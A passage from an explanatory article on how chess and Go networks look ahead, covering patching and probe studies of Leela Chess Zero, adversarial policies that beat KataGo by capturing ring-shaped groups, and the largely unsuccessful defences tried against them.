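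For each puzzle, they also needed a second board to copy activations from. They made many small random changes to the puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. A change that matters only to the stronger network is more likely to involve a tactic than an obvious feature such as a missing queen. Du didn't have to search for changes this way, because adding one stone to the ladder's path reverses the result.

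Jenner and colleagues then copied all the activations of one square in one layer from the changed board to the original. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other moves. In the early layers, the log odds fell most when they copied the square where the boards differed, and in the late layers, when they copied the square of the first move (g6 in the example).

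In between, the square of the player's next move (h4) became important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 percent. Among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the squares of the two moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50 percent to about 37.

### How the later move affects the first one

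A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads. Each head calculates a weight for every pair of squares, which determines how much information passes from one to the other. In Leela Chess Zero, one head in layer 12 often passes information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. When Jenner and colleagues set the weight between those two squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

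Other heads follow the way the pieces move. The researchers identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks among the network's 360 heads. When the player's next move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, without removing information about the rook move itself. This kind of blocking reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the longer puzzles. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect. The network apparently uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after it moves.

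The researchers also trained a probe to predict where the player's next move would land. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92 percent applies only to puzzles that the network solves and that have one clearly best line, so it doesn't show that the network usually represents a move two turns ahead in ordinary games. But together with the patching results, it shows that the network represents a future move and uses it.

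Selecting difficult, solved puzzles limits how far these results apply. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent in the original collection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues therefore present their results as proof that look-ahead exists in such a network, but don't claim that the network uses it in every position.

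Leaving out the puzzles the network failed was less of a problem. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on the forgotten puzzles, which the network solves in a middle layer and then gets wrong, and found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. In 61.6 percent of these puzzles, the one weight in layer 12 still had more influence than the head's other 4,095 combined. The network's look-ahead therefore doesn't depend on its final answer being right.

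### Up to seven moves, in some positions

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Cruz also sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land, labeling each puzzle with one digit per move and using a new digit for each new square. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent captures on the square of the first move and the player then moves somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice.

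The results differed greatly between types of position. The layer 12 head that Jenner and colleagues found so important mattered most in puzzles of type 112, and in two other types no single head had a strong effect. The fifth move had a large effect in puzzles of type 11223, where the opponent captures twice in a row on the square the player has just moved to. It had almost no effect in type 11233, where the player's fifth move captures on the square of the opponent's fourth. Whether the line ended in checkmate also affected which heads the network relied on.

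The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Cruz had 2,200 puzzles for the seventh move, a tenth as many as for the third and fifth, and the probe's accuracy for that move was low, though still better than on a random network. Patching also showed no significant direct role for the opponent's moves when they landed on different squares from the player's, although probes could read some information about them. This may be because the opponent's replies in these puzzles are often obvious, a possibility Jenner and colleagues also mention.

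Cruz also tested whether the network evaluates more than one line, which Jenner and colleagues hadn't done. In 609 puzzles, the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. When Cruz disrupted the activations on the square of a later move in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the other line. So it seems to compare the consequences of two options, which is closer to search than following a single line.

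### Looking ahead or recognising a pattern

It's still possible that the network has learned many tactical patterns that each span several moves. A network that had memorised the knight sacrifice as a pattern would also need to check that the rook can reach h4 and that nothing guards the square. Its activations for h4 would then affect the knight move, and a probe could learn to read them, even if the network never represented the position after the sacrifice. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

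This ambiguity is smaller for Leela Zero's ladders, because channel 118 hardly reacts when the ladder disappears. In chess, the network reuses its parts, which is evidence that it has learned something more general than separate memorised patterns. The rook heads matter whenever the next move is with a rook, whatever the tactic, and the head in layer 12 processes the third, fourth and fifth moves of a line much as it processes the first three. A stronger test would be to leave one kind of checkmate out of the training games and see whether the network still finds it from its knowledge of how the pieces move.

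Even if the chess network looks seven moves ahead, the same ability would not be enough for long ladders, because seven moves take a ladder less than two diagonal steps across the board. Ladder moves are more regular than chess moves, so a Go network might learn to follow them further. But Leela Zero can detect a breaker eight or nine points away within its first five blocks, and training would do little to encourage a long simulation when checking the diagonal gives the same answer.

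The method Jenner and colleagues used on chess could help to settle how the Go network checks the diagonal. They changed every activation on one square, whereas Du changed one channel over the whole board. A combined experiment would copy channel 118 at one point at a time. If the network detects paths, the points between the ladder and the breaker should matter in an order that follows the signal as it moves towards the ladder, a progression there is no reason to expect if the network has memorised whole arrangements.

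## Opponents trained to find misjudged positions

Researchers usually test networks on positions from ordinary games or on positions where they already suspect a weakness, such as ladders. These tests can miss a weakness that nobody suspects and that ordinary games rarely expose. If a network misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one game in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 games has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Even if the sample does contain one, the mistake hardly changes the network's overall score. But an opponent that can steer towards that kind of position may win nearly every game.

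Self-play doesn't supply an opponent that finds the positions a network misjudges, because both players have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's weights fixed while they trained an adversary to play against it. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in these games, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When its tree search reached KataGo's turn, it drew the move from KataGo's policy network. This requires running that network on chosen positions but not seeing its weights.

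A random player loses every game against a strong program, so the adversary first faced an early version of KataGo without search. Once the adversary won often enough, Wang and colleagues moved on to later versions, and then gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 playouts a move.

Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo's raw network to pass too early, which ended the game at a moment when the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and repeated the training. The second adversary found a flaw in how KataGo judges stones. It lures KataGo into building a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a closed ring, and then captures the whole ring. With 600 playouts a move of its own, it had these results against KataGo's strongest network of the time:

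| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are uncertain by more than 10 points either way, but at 4,096 playouts KataGo is already far stronger than any human. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

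The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice on the research team beat it. Since it still beats KataGo, which beats top professionals, it can't be winning through general skill.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It had never trained against either program, and its search still treated both as if they were KataGo. Yet when Wu entered test positions with cyclic groups into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program by hand, all three badly misjudged the groups. The adversary won few games because it lacked practice in steering its new opponents into building such groups.

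People can also steer the programs into positions they misjudge. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each at 100,000 playouts a move, without computer help. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server, and beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The method is to set up a small group for the program to surround, surround the program's stones in turn, and make the capture certain before the program reacts, while holding enough of the rest of the board to win. Since a person can do this in many different games, the flaw covers a class of positions rather than a single sequence of moves.

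### How a ring of stones dies

Here is a simplified example on an 11 by 11 board. KataGo plays Black (X) and moves next.

```
11 . . . . . . . . . . .
10 . . . . O . . . . . .
9  . . O O . O O O . . .
8  . O X X X X X X O . .
7  . O X O O O O X O . .
6  . O X O . . O X O . .
5  . O X O O O O X O . .
4  . O X X X X X X O . .
3  . . O O O . O O . . .
2  . . . . . O . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . . . . .
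   A B C D E F G H J K L
```

Eighteen black stones form a ring around ten white ones, and more white stones surround the ring. The ring has two liberties, E9 and F3. The white group inside also has two, E6 and F6.

Black can still win this race by playing F6, which puts the inner group in atari. If White answers at E9, Black plays E6 and captures ten stones with a liberty to spare. If White captures the stone at F6 by playing E6, the inner group still has only one liberty, so Black plays F6 again and captures eleven. Either capture leaves the ring with plenty of room inside.

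If Black plays elsewhere, White takes E9 and puts the ring in atari. Black needs two moves to capture the inner group, while White needs one to capture the ring. A black stone at F3 would have no liberty, so Black can't extend. White then plays F3 and removes all 18 stones.

A beginner who counts liberties can see the capture coming. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and often changed that estimate only one move before the capture, when it was too late. Wang and colleagues examined 25 lost games in which KataGo used 1,600 playouts, and found that its last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games that it lost with 10 million playouts, against a more fully trained adversary, the average was 8.4. The adversary had apparently learned to make the capture unavoidable earlier,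 so KataGo had to search further ahead to prevent it.

More search helps KataGo avoid some traps. In eight of ten decisive positions from the 1,600-playout games, it found a winning move when given 500,000 playouts. But in five positions that Wang and colleagues took from games KataGo had lost with a million playouts, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The network's misjudgement steers the search into other lines, as can happen with a long ladder.

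### Counting around a ring

Wu proposed an explanation in a 2023 discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Since convolutions pass information only between neighbouring points, an easy way for a network to count a large group's liberties is to pass partial counts along the stones, with each stone adding its own liberties. This gives the right total for a row of stones once the counts reach the end, but in a ring the counts keep going round because there is no end.

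Number the ring's stones in the diagram from 1 to 18 in clockwise order. Let L(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i, and let c(i) be the count arriving from the stone before it, starting at 0. If each layer computes

c(i) ← c(i − 1) + L(i − 1),

where stone 0 means stone 18, then after 18 layers every stone has a count of 2, which is correct. After 36 layers the count is 4, and after 72 it is 8. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks, or about 80 convolutional layers.

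To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which stones a count has already passed. A computer program that walks through connected points without marking the ones it has visited has the same flaw, and works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of normal games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace the simple method with a more complicated one. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are very common, and a few layers can recognise them whole. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this account is broadly right.

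One objection in the discussion was that KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, because KataGo fails only when a large ring is present. In many positions, the misjudgement disappeared when Wu edited the board to break the ring, even if the inner group stayed fully enclosed. This is good evidence that the ring matters, but it doesn't show that the network counts anything twice.

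KataGo's liberty planes are a problem for this version of the idea because they give the network the exact liberty count for the ring in the diagram. A false count of eight should not mislead the network at that stage, though it could have earlier, when the ring had more than three liberties.

Wu suspects that the network also miscounts eyes, which would explain why it can rate a ring-shaped group as safe even when the group has few liberties. An eye is an empty point or small empty area that a group encloses. The opponent can't play the final stone inside an eye unless that stone takes the group's last liberty. A group with two eyes is therefore permanently safe, even if it has only two liberties, because filling one eye always leaves the other. If the network counts a ring's only eye twice, it will rate a group in danger as permanently alive.

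Wu also expects eyes to be easier to study than liberties. Strong players care less about the number of liberties than about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to fill them, including preparatory moves, which can depend on the fight the group is in. A network probably tracks something similarly fuzzy, so it's hard to say what a probe should look for. An eye usually either exists or doesn't, and only the first two matter. The effect of overcounting eyes is also easier to predict, because a group with two or more eyes lives whatever surrounds it, whereas a group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and everything around it is safe.

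One could test whether a circulating count causes the error by comparing pairs of boards with the same one-eyed group, closed into a ring on one board and left with a gap on the other. A probe for the number of eyes, fitted to ordinary groups, should give a count of one on both boards in the early layers. In later layers the count should rise above one only for the closed ring, and it should rise later for longer rings because it has further to travel. The decisive test would be to copy the activations at a few neighbouring stones from the open board to the closed one. If the hypothesis is right, interrupting the count at one place should be enough for the value network's output to reflect the danger to the group.

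Wang and colleagues took a first step in this direction by comparing KataGo's activations on three pairs of boards. In each pair, changing one or two stones broke the ring but left every group's safety and the best moves the same. The clearest differences were in two or three channels of layer 26. The same channels had changed in a version of KataGo that had trained on cyclic groups, and they showed nothing unusual in a control pair whose ring was already broken. These channels seem to respond to closed rings, but they differed across the whole board, not just along the stones, and Wang and colleagues point out that the error may start in earlier layers. They also didn't change any activations, so they did not test the double counting itself.

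### Large groups that form no ring

Double counting can't explain every mistake about large groups. Leela Zero sometimes fails to detect that a large group is in atari. In the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a player describes a game in which Leela Zero's network 203 estimated its chance of winning at up to 90 percent and failed to account for the danger of filling its own liberty. Raising the search to 10,000 playouts didn't help. Wu takes such cases to mean that the network has learned layers of rules of thumb that nearly always work, and that many of the exceptions are too rare for training to correct.

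KataGo's raw network had a similar weakness despite its liberty planes. When the adversary was about 40 percent of the way through its training, and had not yet specialised in rings, it was winning by giving KataGo a huge group with few liberties, surrounded by kos and single stones in atari. Most of these groups were not rings. KataGo often lost such a group by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect two groups. The attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 playouts, probably because the capture usually came on the next move, where even a modest search finds it. Rings were the better target because the danger to them begins many moves before the capture.

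### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began adding cyclic groups to its training in December 2022. About 0.08 percent of self-play games initially started from positions Wu had selected by hand, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Within months, the original adversary was losing all its games against a KataGo network using a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated network, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 playouts, still by capturing cyclic groups.

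Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training adversaries against each. The new adversaries had only 6 blocks, like the original one, and used 600 playouts a move. The table gives the win rates of the ring-capturing adversaries at the two search settings where most results are comparable.

| Network under attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 playouts | At 65,536 playouts |
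|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence, 2022 | 97% | – |
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | – | 78% |

In the two KataGo networks trained with added positions, defending against one attack gave little protection against the next. After the developers added positions from the adversary that had won 65 percent of its games, its win rate fell to 3 percent. With only a modest amount of further training, Tseng and colleagues turned an older adversary into one that won 75 percent of its games with a larger, longer ring.

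They also found an attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't use rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and can't recapture because of superko, a rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board. This brings the adversary's dead group back to life. The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 playouts, although KataGo has an input plane for moves that superko forbids. People find it harder to copy than the ring attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a human player used it successfully against KataGo without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 playouts failed.

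For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95 percent of the time with 256 playouts, and it kept beating the earlier ones. An adversary from outside these rounds, trained less than 5 percent as much as the defender, still won 81 percent of games at 512 playouts. It won only 4 percent at 4,096 playouts, so the defence did make KataGo harder to attack. But the defence also weakened KataGo's general play, and the network from before the nine rounds beat the final one in 66 percent of games.

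Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution causes the vulnerability by training a 16-layer transformer, which does not have to pass counts from stone to stone. They trained it by self-play until, with enough search, it could beat professionals. It was as vulnerable as the other networks, and at 512 playouts it lost 2.5 percent of games to the original adversary, which had not played it before.

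This result weakens the part of Wu's explanation about convolution, though Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might do better or worse. A transformer can still learn to combine counts from neighbouring stones, and its self-play games contain just as few dangerous rings, so the lack of examples is the more likely common cause. In *Beyond the Board*, Wu adds that the attack on the transformer and the new attack on the nine-round network both still target cyclic groups, and doubts that the particular variant an adversary finds means much.

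Ju and colleagues had more success with ResTNet, which combines convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, attacks succeeded 70.44 percent of the time against a purely convolutional network and 23.91 percent of the time against ResTNet. The mean squared error in recognising cyclic groups fell from 2.58 to 1.07. Both networks were trained on the same games, so the architecture must account for the improvement. But these attacks were already known, and KataGo also learned to resist known attacks before new adversaries beat it. Nobody seems to have trained an adversary against ResTNet, so its 23.91 percent can't be compared with the win rates in the table.

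It is unknown whether KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 could withstand an adversary trained against them, because the newest network in any published attack dates from May 2024. KataGo has since moved to larger networks and then to transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells game analysis, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but it covers ordinary games, not deliberate attacks. The current networks have had far more training on cyclic groups than those in the table, but the record of earlier repairs is not encouraging.

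### Whether KataGo knows what a living group is

Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". That describes the results well, but it does not show what the network has learned about living groups, which are groups the opponent can't capture.

On one reading, the network never learned the concept of life. It learned signs that go along with life in ordinary games, and the adversary found positions where those signs are misleading. A participant in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argued that KataGo had learned something very close to, but distinct from, the real concept of liberties. The failed repairs support this reading, because a network that understood why one ring was in danger should have recognised the next. The adversaries' rings differ mainly in their size, their place on the board and the shape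 of the stones inside, and these differences hardly matter to a person. Tseng and colleagues note that even an amateur can defend against the attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the inner group.

The other reading is that KataGo has the concept of a living group but misapplies it to rare shapes, as people do. One of the life-and-death problems that Shih and colleagues studied contains two of the rare shapes in which a player sacrifices stones and then captures back. It is hard even for experienced players, who know what a living group is. Wu's edited positions also fit this reading, because changing one stone to open the ring is often enough to restore the right judgement. If the network had only a loose collection of signs, its errors should be scattered over many kinds of large group.

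People differ from KataGo in how they learn from the mistake. An experienced player who misses the recapture can follow the moves once, see that the stones come off the board, and recognise the idea in other shapes. The player can check a judgement against the definition. KataGo's search does something similar when it follows a line to the capture, but its raw network can't. The network needed thousands of games to improve on each new kind of ring.

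Resisting the attack would not prove understanding either. An early KataGo network resisted the attacks on huge groups better than later ones did, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves that happened to save its stones. Some human beginners similarly rush to capture stones that are already dead, which would protect them from the ring attack by accident. They lose that protection once they learn that the capture usually wastes a move.

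The second reading is therefore closer to the truth for groups that come up in normal play, where the network correctly judges countless positions it has never seen, and the first is closer for closed rings. The network seems to have a method that works on nearly all groups but no definition to use when the method fails. A sharper test would train a network on rings of some sizes and in some parts of the board, then try it on the rest without further training. If it judged those correctly, it would have learned what the rings have in common.
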